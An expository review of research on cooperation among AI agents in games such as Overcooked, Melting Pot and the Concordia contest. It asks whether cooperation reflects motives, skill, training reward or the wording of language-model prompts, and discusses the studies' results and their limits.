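In the standard research version of Overcooked, two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, transfer it to a dish and deliver it, which earns both cooks 20 points. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built this version for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. They wanted to know why self-play, which had produced strong players of competitive games, might fail with human teammates. In a two-player game of pure conflict, an opponent's mistakes can only help an agent that prepared for a perfect opponent, but in Overcooked, an agent that relies on a perfect partner loses points when the partner makes mistakes.

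The researchers trained some agents by self-play and another alongside a model that imitated recorded human players. They paired the agents with 60 people in five kitchens. The agent trained with the imitation model did better than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about as well as the best self-play agent in the other two.

Carroll and colleagues described the self-play agents in a ring-shaped kitchen as "very headstrong". The agents played as if everyone would move around the ring in one direction, and when a person came the other way they kept colliding until the person gave way. The other agent sometimes kept to its own route and sometimes followed the human's. The researchers present these observations as speculative, but their explanation is plausible. A self-play agent had trained only with partners that moved as it did, so it had no occasion to learn to give way. Both kinds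 of agent learned to maximise the number of soups the team delivered, and blocking the corridor did not help either of them do that.

Language models raise two further problems. First, the task may be too easy. *Theory of Scene* (2026) reports that, in a kitchen where both agents can reach everything, every method delivers the dish in almost every game, so the researchers had to compare how many dishes each method produced. Second, the prompt may ask for the behaviour being studied. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026), the prompt for one agent in a burrito kitchen includes the instruction "cooperate with the teammate to maximize score", so the agent may help only because it was told to.

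### Counting who helps whom

A high team score does not even guarantee that the two cooks worked together. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) checks this by describing each action by its preconditions, which must hold before a player can perform it, and its effects, which hold afterwards. Two actions by different players are interdependent if the effects of the first satisfy the preconditions of the second. For example, one cook puts an onion on the counter, and the other can then pick it up.

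Some exchanges achieve nothing, so the researchers count an interdependence as constructive only if it meets two conditions. The object must contribute to the goal, as an onion does if it ends up in a delivered soup. It also must not go in a circle, as it would if the second cook handed the same onion back.

The researchers compared two kitchens. In Forced Coordination, a barrier separates the cooks, so neither can make a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, each cook can do the whole job, but passing onions across the central counter saves a long walk. They tested four agents, called COLE, MEP, HSP and FCP, that other teams had designed to work with unfamiliar partners. All four had trained with a varied population of partners and learned mainly from the task score.

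The first partner was a script that kept putting onions on the counter in Counter Circuit. The agents ignored between 76% and 100% of these chances to cooperate. COLE scored 36 points on average but took part in only 0.60 constructive interdependencies per game, while full cooperation with the script would have produced about 4.4. HSP and FCP scored zero. When playing with copies of themselves in the same kitchen, COLE and HSP both scored 120, but COLE's teams averaged 10.23 constructive interdependencies and HSP's only 1.82, a difference the score alone would not have shown.

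Biswas and colleagues then recruited 36 students, five of them for a pilot. Each participant played 16 one-minute rounds with different AI partners and rated the partner after each round. The table gives the four agents' average results with these participants.

| Agent | Counter Circuit: score | Counter Circuit: constructive interdependencies | Forced Coordination: score | Forced Coordination: constructive interdependencies |
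|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.21 | 1.89 | 56.87 | 11.37 |
| MEP | 50.00 | 0.92 | 44.10 | 8.69 |
| HSP | 41.11 | 1.38 | 60.55 | 12.05 |
| FCP | 22.55 | 0.97 | 35.34 | 7.06 |

COLE's teams scored more in Counter Circuit than in Forced Coordination, with about a sixth as much cooperation. Across teams, the correlation between score and constructive interdependence was 0.81 in Forced Coordination and only 0.19 in Counter Circuit. The high correlation in Forced Coordination is expected, because a team there cannot deliver a soup without passing items across the counter. The best team with COLE there scored 100 points with 20 constructive interdependencies. At the standard 20 points per soup, that is five soups with four interdependencies each, enough for three onions and a dish.

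In Counter Circuit, the agents failed to take up between 70% and 98% of the openings people gave them to cooperate. Yet on a five-point scale, participants rated their agreement that the partner had responded to their attempts to work together at an average of 3.33, slightly but significantly above the neutral 3. So neither the game score nor the human partner's impression was a good guide to how much cooperation took place.

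The measure counts any onion on the counter as an opening, even if the person only wanted to free their hands. It doesn't count stepping out of the way or sensibly taking on a separate job, so a low count can mean an efficient division of labour. It also records how a team worked but not why, and in Forced Coordination even a completely selfish cook has to pass onions to earn anything.

The researchers also retrained three of the agents with a small bonus for constructive interdependence, using the reward

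*r* = *r*(task) + 0.3 · *r*(teaming)

Cooperation rose steadily during training, and the task score stayed about the same. The agents learned the behavior that the new reward reinforced, as did the altruistic river-cleaners in McKee and colleagues' work.

### Is accommodating a partner considerate?

An obvious objection to this account is that skill alone doesn't explain why somebody adapts to a partner. We call good players considerate when they slow down for a beginner, give simpler hints, and change route when a partner seems confused. A skilled player could also refuse to make the effort.

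With a shared score, however, a player who refuses to adapt loses points too. An agent that gives way in the ring-shaped kitchen avoids a collision that would delay both cooks, and Alice benefits herself when she removes the wall for a partner who may not understand her signal. A selfish player with a good model of its partner would do the same in both cases. Adapting to strangers could therefore reveal more about an agent's dispositions in games such as Melting Pot, where the players' interests partly conflict.

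The objection is stronger when the agent's partner cares about something other than the score. *Controllable Complementarity* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2025) found that people playing Overcooked often do. Its 116 participants tried agents whose behaviour they could set, agents with visible but fixed settings, and agents with hidden settings. They found the controllable agent more enjoyable than either alternative, even after the analysis adjusted for the score. In three of the five kitchens, they tended to encourage the agent to do one job and discourage it from another, even though other settings scored as well or better.

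An agent could respect such wishes even when doing so lowered the score, and this would be better evidence of considerateness. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) comes close to a test. It describes a person who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. An agent built with the FCP method ignored this and added onions to the tomatoes, producing a mixture that earned nothing. Even an agent trying only to maximise the score should have helped make tomato soup, so this behaviour looks like another failure to understand the partner. In a cleaner test, tomato soup would earn both players a little less than onion soup, and the agent would know that its partner preferred to make tomato soup.

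As a remedy, that work proposed training agents with partners who had varied preferences. It produced HSP, one of the four agents in Biswas and colleagues' study. HSP still picked up none of the scripted partner's onions. Learning to accommodate some partners had not made it ready to accommodate partners in general, though its score of zero suggests that it may simply have been unable to play that game.

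### Separating the scores

Either game would reveal more about motives if the players no longer shared every point. In Overcooked, the experimenter could award the 20 points for a soup only to the cook who delivers it. Suppose that one cook can hand over the last onion its partner needs, but gives up *c* points of its own by doing so. On the formula above, it should help if

*α* · 20 > (1 − *α*) · *c*

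A cook who loses 5 points by helping should pass the onion if its *α* is above 0.2, but one who loses 20 should do so only if its *α* is above 0.5. Raising the loss in steps would show how large it must be before an agent stops helping.

The ordinary version of the game, in which both cooks are rewarded, would then be a useful control. If an agent passes onions competently in that version but stops when only its partner is rewarded, it clearly has the skill. If it continues, it may still expect a favour in return, so the most informative passes are those made too late in the round for its partner to reciprocate.

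Hanabi already has such a moment, because everyone takes one final turn after a player draws the last card. If players scored only for the cards they played themselves, a player who knew one of their cards would fit could either play it for a point or give up that point to hint to a partner who had yet to move. The experimenter could vary how much the partner's card was worth.

McDonald and Gonzalez added private rewards to Overcooked, such as extra reward for an agent's own deliveries. They did this during training to make the agent's habits adjustable, so its later behaviour reflected the setting they had chosen. To test a language model's motives, the experimenter would have to change the payoffs in the game itself and leave out any instruction to cooperate.

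## Melting Pot and the Concordia contest: mixed motives under a set reward

In most Melting Pot games each agent has its own score, and helping a partner can lower it. Cooperation there might therefore be better evidence of motives than cooperation in Hanabi or Overcooked. Supporters of the skill view reply that a trained agent still pursues a reward that somebody chose. An agent trained on its own points will learn to cooperate where that earns it points, while one trained on the group's points will learn to raise the group's total. In both cases, the agent's cooperation reflects the training reward and how well it learned.

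### How Melting Pot tests a trained group

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) tests how well agents cope with others they did not encounter in training. A substrate is a game world, including its map, objects and rules. Researchers can train their agents, called the focal population, in a substrate for as long as they like. For the test, some of these agents stop learning and enter the same substrate with an unfamiliar background population. A scenario combines a substrate with a particular background population.

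In resident mode, the focal agents outnumber the strangers, which shows whether their arrangements still work when a few outsiders join. In visitor mode, the strangers are the majority and the focal agents have to fit in with them. A third test uses copies of one focal agent for every player, which exposes any agent that does well only because others do the work.

The score is the average number of points per focal agent, and the other agents' points don't count. If three focal agents collect 300, 200 and 100 apples, they score 200, whether the other agents collected 500 apples or none.

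In Clean Up, the game of apple-picking and river-cleaning that McKee and colleagues also used, the best play depends heavily on how the other players behave. This version has seven players, and Leibo and colleagues trained the background players to have particular habits. In one scenario, three focal agents join four unfamiliar background players who mostly clean and rarely eat. The designers' notes say that the "right choice" for the focal agents is to eat apples and leave the cleaning to the others. In another, four focal agents join three background players who never clean, so some of the four have to clean even though the free riders will eat much of the fruit. In a third, the background players alternate between cleaning and eating every 250 steps, and the focal agents do best by cleaning while the background players eat. An agent that permanently stops cooperating the first time it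 sees others eating will do badly there.

A high overall score therefore requires free-riding in some scenarios and contributing to the public good in others, so an agent that always cleaned would lose points.

### Training on the group's points

Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms, each in a selfish version that learned from the agent's own points and a prosocial version that learned from the group's average. For each test scenario, they also made an "exploiter", a selfish agent trained directly on that scenario. Its score gives a rough idea of what is achievable.

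The table shows average points per focal agent for one of the algorithms, V-MPO, in Clean Up and in a version of the prisoner's dilemma where eight players move around a map and meet in pairs.

| Situation | Trained on own points | Trained on group's points | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up: among themselves | 0.0 | 188.6 | – |
| Clean Up: visiting four cleaners | 280.5 | 354.5 | 722.6 |
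| Clean Up: with three free riders | 0.0 | 28.4 | 0.0 |
| Clean Up: with one stranger who cleans if another does | 65.8 | 250.5 | 160.3 |
| Dilemma: among themselves | 7.3 | 18.6 | – |
| Dilemma: visiting seven cooperators | 21.3 | 6.0 | 55.7 |
| Dilemma: with two defectors | 7.0 | 6.2 | 7.8 |

The selfish agents scored zero in Clean Up when they played with each other, but averaged 280.5 points when four strangers did the cleaning. They could pick apples but had not learned to keep the river clean. Even the exploiters scored zero with three free riders, although they had trained in that situation. Leibo and colleagues attribute such failures to selfish learning in games that require cooperation.

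The ranking reverses in the prisoner's dilemma, where the selfish agents scored more than three times as much as the prosocial ones. Their higher score doesn't mean they cooperated better. Defecting against a cooperator earns 4 points instead of 3 and leaves the partner with 0 instead of 3, and the designers' notes describe exploiting the seven cooperators as the rational visitor's objective. The gap was probably wider because, in this version, whoever earns less from an encounter leaves the map for 200 of the 1,000 steps, while a successful defector can go on to meet others. Cooperation alone doesn't explain the prosocial agents' low score, since they averaged 18.6 with one another.

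Across the whole suite, the prosocial versions scored lower than the selfish ones, partly because a shared reward is harder to learn from. An agent can't easily tell whether its own action raised the total, and some agents learn to do very little. Leibo and colleagues add that agents which practise only with cooperators are easy for defectors to exploit. They trained each version only once per world, so individual scores may be unreliable. However, in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues expanded the suite to more than 50 worlds and 250 scenarios, trained each version three times, and found the same overall pattern. The prosocial versions again did best in several social dilemmas, including Clean Up.

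Agapiou and colleagues also show that scores can easily mislead. In a game called Coins, every trained agent appeared to do well because the bottom of the scale was set by random play, which did disastrously. When the researchers watched the agents play, they saw that none had learned to cooperate. In one set of kitchen scenarios, an agent that moved at random outscored all the trained agents because it stayed out of the way of competent strangers, while the trained agents interfered with them.

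The main score leaves out the background players' points, which would be better evidence of how the agents treat others. Leibo and colleagues measured these points separately and found that background players earned more, on average, when playing with prosocial agents, except in the cooking and chemistry games, which those agents had mostly failed to learn. The higher earnings are not surprising, given how the prosocial agents were trained.

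### Motives written into the reward

Researchers can do more than choose between an agent's own points and the group's. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, asked how much agents need to share before they learn to cooperate. Each of *n* agents keeps a proportion *s* of its points and divides the rest equally among the others, so agent *i* learns from

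*R*′ᵢ = *s* · *R*ᵢ + (1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1) · (the sum of the others' points)

At *s* = 1 the agent is entirely selfish. With seven players, *s* = 1/7, or about 0.14, makes everyone's points count equally.

Willis and colleagues first trained agents selfishly, then lowered *s* in steps and continued the training. In Clean Up, the agents reached full cooperation at *s* = 0.25. At that setting, an agent gets 0.25 from an apple it picks and 0.125 from an apple another agent picks, so its own apples still count twice as much. In Commons Harvest, where apples never grow back on a patch once the players have picked it bare, the group's total rose from 295 to 540 as *s* fell from 0.33 to 0.29. These thresholds are estimates from five training runs, and they depend on the learning method as well as the game.

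A recording from Clean Up shows an example of such cooperation. Before they trained with shared rewards, three agents cleaned the river at the start, left when apples appeared, and came back only when the apples had stopped growing. After that training, one of the three cleaned full-time and picked no apples. It received a share of the reward for every apple the others picked, though someone who saw only the map might call its behavior self-sacrifice.

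Designers can write in more complicated motives too. McKee and colleagues' reward, with its preferred split of the points, is a model of social value orientation, the psychologists' term for how a person weighs their own outcomes against other people's. Another option is inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes. In a two-player game, the reward could be

*U* = *r* − *a* · max(*r*′ − *r*, 0) − *b* · max(*r* − *r*′, 0)

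where *r* is the agent's points, *r*′ is its partner's, *a* is the penalty for being behind and *b* the penalty for being ahead. Suppose that *b* is 0.6 and the agent has 10 apples to its partner's 4. Its reward is 10 − 0.6 · 6 = 6.4. If it could hand over an apple, the reward would rise to 9 − 0.6 · 4 = 6.6. So the agent could learn to give apples away.

The reward doesn't fully determine how agents behave, because they can fail to learn what would serve them. Willis and colleagues found an example in a game called Externality Mushrooms. Five agents can eat red mushrooms, worth 1 point to the eater, or green ones, worth 2 points divided equally among all five. Over a whole game, eating green is the better policy even for a selfish agent, because eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, and each agent later benefits when the others eat green ones. But green looks like the generous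 choice, because the eater immediately gets only 0.4 points from a green mushroom, compared with 1 from a red one.

The researchers trained two sets of agents, rewarding each agent only for its own points. Agents that started with all five players present ate almost nothing but red mushrooms. Agents that began alone and met the others one at a time learned to eat more green ones. Both sets had the same selfish reward, so greater concern for others doesn't explain the difference.

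### What remains of a disposition

A trained agent can still have a disposition in a modest sense, because its policy, the rule that turns what it sees into an action, is fixed after training. Willis and colleagues took agents that had learned restraint in Commons Harvest with shared rewards, mixed them with selfishly trained ones, and compared the points each kind earned for itself. The restrained agents kept their habit even though they would have earned more for themselves by playing as the selfish ones did, however many of the others cooperated.

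This persistence is weaker evidence of the agents' priorities than it seems. The agents choose their actions from what they see on the map, which doesn't show the sharing rule, so removing the rule changed nothing they could respond to. By contrast, a person who kept leaving the last apple after learning that they would get no share of the harvest would have shown something about their priorities.

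A habit can even persist when it helps nobody. In the stag hunt, two players get 4 points each if both hunt stag. A player who hunts hare gets 2 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets nothing. Leibo and colleagues' prosocial agents, which used an algorithm called OPRE, averaged 41.6 points among themselves, while selfish agents using the same algorithm averaged 29.5. When they visited a population of hare hunters, the prosocial agents averaged 2.4 and the selfish ones 26.4. The researchers think the prosocial agents had learned only cooperative strategies. Hunting stag didn't help the hare hunters either, so an agent that valued its partner's points would have switched to hare as readily as a selfish one.

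It is reasonable to call these agents cooperative if the word describes how they will treat others on the same map, but it is a poor guide to their behaviour beyond it. Policies in Melting Pot can't move from one substrate to another, because observations and available actions can differ, so one cannot check whether an agent that diligently cleans the river in one game would also leave the last apple in another. A language model can at least attempt both games, although that doesn't show whether trained cooperation carries over.

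### What the Melting Pot contest rewarded

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a 2023 competition that used four of the games, including Clean Up and the prisoner's dilemma. The organisers wanted to encourage cooperative intelligence, which they defined as an agent's ability to achieve its goals "in ways that also promote social welfare", across many environments and partners. They recognised that social skills can also serve bad ends. For example, an agent that can make credible promises of peace may also be able to make credible threats.

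The definition has two parts, but the ranking used only the focal agents' average points. The organisers tried to make the points reflect both parts by choosing scenarios in which an agent could achieve its goals while promoting everyone's welfare, but the highest scorers did not necessarily do both. Twenty-three teams reached the final evaluation on 51 unseen scenarios, and eight of them beat the best earlier result. Some of the successful entries had learned to cooperate, while others followed hand-written rules.

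*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) estimates the abilities behind these scores. The researchers labelled each scenario with the kinds of cooperation it seemed to demand, then fitted a statistical model in which an agent is more likely to succeed the more its ability exceeds the demand. An agent that does well only in scenarios that don't demand a given ability will get a low estimate for that ability, even if its average score is high.

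The leading entries were more likely to score well in scenarios that demanded no prosocial ability, and some lower-ranked entries had stronger cooperative abilities. The winner used a solution hard-coded for the specific game worlds. Tešić and colleagues suggest that at least one top team may have optimised for situations where cooperation was unnecessary. Their estimates depend on the labels, which they say need improvement, and "prosocial ability" here still means a skill. But the analysis does show that an entry could win the contest without having the strongest cooperative abilities.

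### The Concordia contest

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest 2024* later applied the same approach to language models and kept the earlier definition of cooperative intelligence. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025), which reports the results, puts more weight on mutual gains, meaning outcomes that leave both the agent and its partners better off. A cooperatively intelligent agent finds and secures such gains with a wide range of partners and settings.

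Concordia works like a tabletop role-playing game. Agents describe in ordinary language what they want to do, and a "Game Master" that also relies on a language model decides what happens. The contest had five environments.

| Environment | What the agents do | Where their interests conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Reality Show | Talk, then play short games such as the prisoner's dilemma | A contestant can break an agreement for points |
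| Pub Coordination | Choose a pub for an evening with friends | Friends prefer different pubs, and some close unexpectedly |
| Haggling | Bargain over the price of fruit | Both sides want a deal, but at different prices |
| Labor Collective Action | Decide each day whether to strike or work | A strike needs numbers, but those who work earn wages |
| State Formation | Negotiate an alliance of two villages against raiders | Each village would like the other to contribute more |

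Entrants didn't know which scenarios or partners their agents would face in the final evaluation. They all had to use the same language model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. They submitted the code around it, which could store memories, do calculations, and prompt the model with questions or advice. Using the same model made the contest fairer, but it also limits what we can learn about dispositions from the results. If one entry haggled more generously than another, the difference came from its code and prompts, since the model was identical.

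Twenty-five teams submitted agents. The average score was 0.426, on a scale where 0 is the lowest possible score in each scenario and 1 is the highest. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline called the "rational agent". The organisers had labelled each scenario in advance with the skills they expected it to require. Scores were between 10 and 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best entries differed from the baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion.

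Smith and colleagues describe agents that lost track of the task, made selfish decisions, or acted inconsistently with their intended strategy. Entrants reported that their agents' later actions often didn't match their words. An agent that promises to join a strike and then goes to work may look dishonest, but a small model could do the same because it lost track of the task. The researchers blame many of the failures on the limitations of Gemma 2, which is far weaker than the models of late 2026. Several entrants also said their agents had scored much higher in the development phase, so some may have adapted too closely to the practice scenarios. The low average is therefore not good evidence of what current models could do.

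The rankings also depended on which entries were competing. MegaMind, an entry that picked a personality to counter its opponents, ranked first in the main evaluation by Elo, the rating system used in chess. In a final round between the top five entries and the baseline, it ranked last by Elo and fourth by three other methods. The entry that won the final had ranked fourth in the main evaluation.

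### Kind agents and shrewd ones

The winning entry's author described its core idea as finding common ground with others while "not forgetting personal expected profit". That strategy makes sense in a contest about mutual gain, and an agent can follow it without caring about anyone. Another team said it had tried to manipulate its opponents' reasoning by repeating and altering their statements.

Smith and colleagues designed most of the scenarios so that an agent would do well only by taking opportunities for mutual gain. This makes the score a better measure of cooperation, because an agent that cheats should usually lose, but a poor measure of motive, because a selfish agent also has good reason to cooperate, as in Hanabi.

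Kind and selfish agents might still differ in how they divide the gains. Suppose a basket of fruit is worth 2 coins to the seller and 5 to the buyer, so any price in between benefits both. A kind seller might accept 3 coins, while a shrewd one might hold out for 4.50. If the seller's score is its profit, the kind seller gets 1 and the shrewd one gets 2.50. The shrewd seller would then rank higher, provided its price didn't make the buyer walk away.

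The contests are defensible as measures of ability, since an agent that reliably finds good deals for both sides is useful whatever its motives. But its motives matter when it meets a partner it can safely exploit, and Melting Pot already has suitable tests for that case. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, a single agent visits seven strangers who cooperate until their partners have defected twice, then defect for the rest of the game. Leibo and colleagues expect the visitor to do best by cooperating until near the end, then defecting when there is no time left for retaliation. An agent that gave enough weight to its partners' points would keep cooperating.

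The two agents would behave alike for most of the game, and the one that defected at the end would get the higher official score. An observer who also recorded the strangers' points and the timing of each defection could tell the agents apart. For an agent trained by reinforcement learning, these records would mostly confirm which reward its designers had used. A language model's choice could be more informative if its prompt left the goal open.

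## The view that play mostly reflects wording and setting

If a prompt leaves the goal open, a language model has to infer from the rest of the text what kind of situation it is in. Supporters of the third view think this inference largely determines how the model plays. The inference can depend on the name of the game, the story around it, the language, the layout of the prompt or the size of the numbers. If such details can make a cooperating model defect while the incentives stay the same, a cooperation rate describes how the model answered one prompt and is poor evidence of its values or of any general skill at games.

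### The name of a game

Wording also affects how people play. In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Liberman, Samuels and Ross had American students and Israeli pilots play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under one of two names, the Wall Street Game or the Community Game. According to Mitchell Hamline's *Aaron Wall Street Game Teaching Note* (2024), people were far less likely to cooperate under the Wall Street name, and most ended with fewer points.

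Other people who tried to predict the players' choices greatly underestimated the effect of the game's name. The name predicted those choices better than the players' reputations among acquaintances, which did not distinguish those who cooperated from those who defected. Andreoni and Miller's students made consistent choices, but the researchers varied the price of giving and not the description of the task, so their results leave open whether a different name would have produced different preferences.

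### Stories told to language models

*Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (Lorè and Heydari, 2023), an early test with language models, compared the effect of the story around a game with the effect of its payoffs. Lorè and Heydari built four games by rearranging the payoffs 10, 5, 3 and 2. In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation earns each player 5 points and a lone defector gets 10. In Prisoner's Delight, mutual cooperation earns 10 each and a lone defector gets 5, so cooperating is better whatever the partner does. In the other two games, the best move depends on what the partner does. They combined each game with five stories, including a summit between heads of state, a meeting of chief executives and a chat between friends, and ran every combination 300 times per model.

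GPT-3.5's choices depended more on the story than on the game. It often defected even in Prisoner's Delight, and in one explanation it treated 2 points as more than 3. GPT-4 mostly followed the payoffs, except in the friends story, where it cooperated in almost every game. Llama 2 responded to both the story and the payoffs. These models are now very old, and the friends story may have changed the goal as well as the setting. In its explanations, GPT-4 listed preserving the friendship as an objective in that story, but assumed in the business story that both firms wanted profit.

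Robinson and Burden (2025), in *Framing the Game*, used many more stories. They had a language model write 100 for each combination of ten topics, three relationships between the players, and a real or imaginary world. Each story was meant to describe a prisoner's dilemma without giving the payoffs as numbers. GPT-4o cooperated with allies 72% of the time and with enemies 44%. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in 75% of the stories about 21st-century world politics but 26% of those about sport. The models often recognised the prisoner's dilemma, but their choices varied just as much when they did.

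The variation was fairly orderly. A simple statistical model given only the topic, the relationship, the kind of world and the order of the options predicted between 70% and 74% of each language model's choices. But just swapping the letters labeling the two options changed 15% of the decisions by Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 21% of GPT-4o's.

Some of the stories may not have preserved the dilemma. In one, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank each choose between strict and flexible loans. If both cooperate, they achieve "a moderate level of success" in stabilising economies. If only the World Bank defects, it gains "a short-term reputation boost". A reader could reasonably prefer the success, and defecting would then no longer be the dominant action. A model that cooperated here might have valued the outcomes differently from the hidden payoff table.

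### When context should matter

People who think these games reveal dispositions can accept most of these results, because context often should affect a choice. Someone who is generous with a friend and bargains hard with a car dealer can still have stable values, since different norms apply to the two situations. In a game, the accompanying story may be a player's only information about which norms apply.

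A name can also change what players expect of one another. Suppose that mutual cooperation earns 2 points each, mutual defection earns 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the partner gets 0. Suppose also that a player dislikes exploiting a cooperative partner as much as losing 2 points. If the partner cooperates with probability *p*, the two actions are worth

cooperate: 2*p*

defect: *p* · (3 − 2) + (1 − *p*) · 1 = 1

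This player should cooperate if *p* is above one half. If the name "Community Game" raises its estimate of *p* from 40% to 60%, it will switch from defecting to cooperating without any change in its values. In a repeated game, like the one Liberman and colleagues used, even a purely self-interested player's best move can depend on what it expects others to do.

This defence works well for GPT-4o's preference for allies over enemies, but not for a decision that changes when two options swap letters, because the letters carry no information about the partner or the norms. Robinson and Burden say it is still an open question how context should affect behaviour. For some changes, though, game theory gives an exact answer. The clearest case is multiplying every payoff by the same positive number, which should not change how an agent plays.

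### Multiplying every payoff

Suppose that an action earns *a* points if the partner cooperates and *b* points if the partner defects. Its expected payoff is *p* · *a* + (1 − *p*) · *b*. If the experimenter multiplies all the payoffs by a positive number *λ*, the expected payoff becomes

*p* · *λa* + (1 − *p*) · *λb* = *λ* · [*p* · *a* + (1 − *p*) · *b*]

Multiplying all the points by a positive factor *λ* multiplies the value of every action by *λ*, so the actions keep the same ranking. This is also true for an altruist who gives weight *α* to the partner's points, because those points are multiplied by *λ* too. In a repeated game, the totals are multiplied by the same factor, so the ranking again stays the same.

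The argument assumes that a player values points in proportion to their number, which need not be true of money. Even so, large sums don't always change how people play. Oberholzer-Gee, Waldfogel and White (2003), in *Social Learning and Coordination in High-Stakes Games*, studied a television game show in which contestants could never earn more by cooperating. Almost half cooperated anyway, and contestants behaved the same whether they were playing for $200 or more than $10,000.

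Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested this point on five language models. Each model played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against a copy of itself. The prompt used the traditional story of two prisoners and gave the payoffs as penalties. On the basic scale, each player received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received no penalty and its partner received 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten numbers ranging from 0.01 to 1,000. They wrote the prompts in English, French, Arabic, Chinese and Vietnamese, and gave each player a one-sentence persona, either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". The five models played 10,000 games in all.

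The table shows each model's lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten scales. The last two columns show how many percentage points higher its cooperation rate was under the cooperative persona than under the selfish one. A negative number means the rate was higher under the selfish persona.

| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Persona effect, scales 0.01 and 0.1 | Persona effect, larger scales |
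|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% | −22.2 | +20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% | 49.4% | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% | −44.1 | −30.3 |

Every model's cooperation varied by more than chance would explain. Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were larger. GPT also cooperated more as the penalties grew, while Qwen cooperated slightly less. Because the models changed in different directions, their average varied by only 15.4 percentage points, even though Grok's rate varied by almost 64. In an earlier version of the study, which tested three older models at three scales, every model cooperated more at the two larger scales. That pattern did not hold for the newer models.

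At the two smallest scales, where no penalty was above 1, all five models cooperated more when the prompt gave them a selfish persona. At larger scales, the personas had the expected effect on Claude and Gemini and no clear effect on GPT, but Qwen and Grok still cooperated more with the selfish persona. Huynh and colleagues think these two models may have misunderstood whom they were supposed to cooperate with. In a story about an interrogation, a "cooperative" prisoner might be one who helps the police, which means betraying the other prisoner. But the story was equally ambiguous at every scale, so this doesn't explain why Claude and Gemini reversed at larger scales.

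Random error is not a good explanation either. In the formula that Abels and colleagues used, the probability of an action depends on exp(*β* · *V*), so dividing all the payoffs by 100 has the same effect as dividing *β* by 100, which should make choices more random. But Qwen's choices at the small scales were far from random, since its cooperation differed by 91 points between the two personas.

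A player could have a principled reason to respond to the size of the penalties. If it valued cooperation itself at 1 point, it would cooperate when defecting saved 0.02 points but not when defecting saved 2,000. Such a player would cooperate less as the penalties grew, but GPT and Grok cooperated more.

Huynh and colleagues offer several other explanations but cannot choose between them. The story and persona stay the same while the numbers change, so a model may give the text more weight when the numbers are small. Models may also process fractions differently from whole numbers, or repeat a distorted version of what people write about high stakes. Differences in how companies train their assistants could explain why results differ between models. Number format had little effect in Gemini, the only model the researchers checked. Writing its penalties with three decimal places instead of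 two changed its cooperation by about one percentage point, while raising the scale from 0.1 to 1 changed it by almost ten.

Sensitivity to scale also depended on language, and four of the five models were most sensitive in English, where Grok's cooperation rate varied by more than 85 points. Culture may not be the reason, because the prompts were not exact equivalents. The Arabic and Chinese versions listed penalties but told the models to maximise their reward. This makes comparisons between languages unreliable, but it doesn't affect comparisons between scales in the same language.

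The same data also cast doubt on the models' skill at repeated games, where a good player usually has to respond to its partner. Each of the five models' moves depended more on its own previous move than on its partner's, although the difference was small for Claude. Qwen was slightly less likely to cooperate after its partner had cooperated.

Other conditions produce much steadier play. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) used a single prisoner's dilemma, asked the models to maximise their own points, and let them reason before answering. They also told each model how similar its partner's decision-making was to its own, which made several models cooperate. Multiplying the payoffs by 3 or 10 did not qualitatively change how any of the five models tested this way played, including Claude Haiku 4.5. However, they tried no multiplier below 1, and the largest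 changes in the other study were at the low end. Their prompt also had no prison story or persona. Sensitivity to payoff scale therefore seems to depend on the rest of the prompt, but it is unclear which part matters most.

### The same content in a different form

A prompt's layout can affect cooperation more than moral language does. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave models the persona of a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff, written as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time over ten rounds with the paragraph and 23.0% with the list. Retelling the game in terms of morality or risk changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by at most 19.3 percentage points. Changing the layout shifted cooperation by up to 77.7 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 but by at most 7.7 for DeepSeek V3.2.

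These figures partly reflect how the copies reacted to each other. One defection can provoke another, so a modest difference in how a model responds to its instructions can become a large difference in the result. When GPT-5.2 played four fixed strategies instead of a copy of itself, the same change from paragraph to list moved its cooperation by 27.1 points on average, which is still a lot for a change that was not supposed to alter the meaning.

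Kundu and colleagues also found that some models respond to how a partner's similarity is worded. It should make no difference whether a prompt calls the partner's reasoning 80% similar or 20% different, and Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini behaved much the same either way. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but consistently defected when the prompt stated the difference instead. With that wording, Gemma 4 31B cooperated only if the difference was zero. Each rate came from ten answers, so small gaps between rates mean little, but the gaps here are large.

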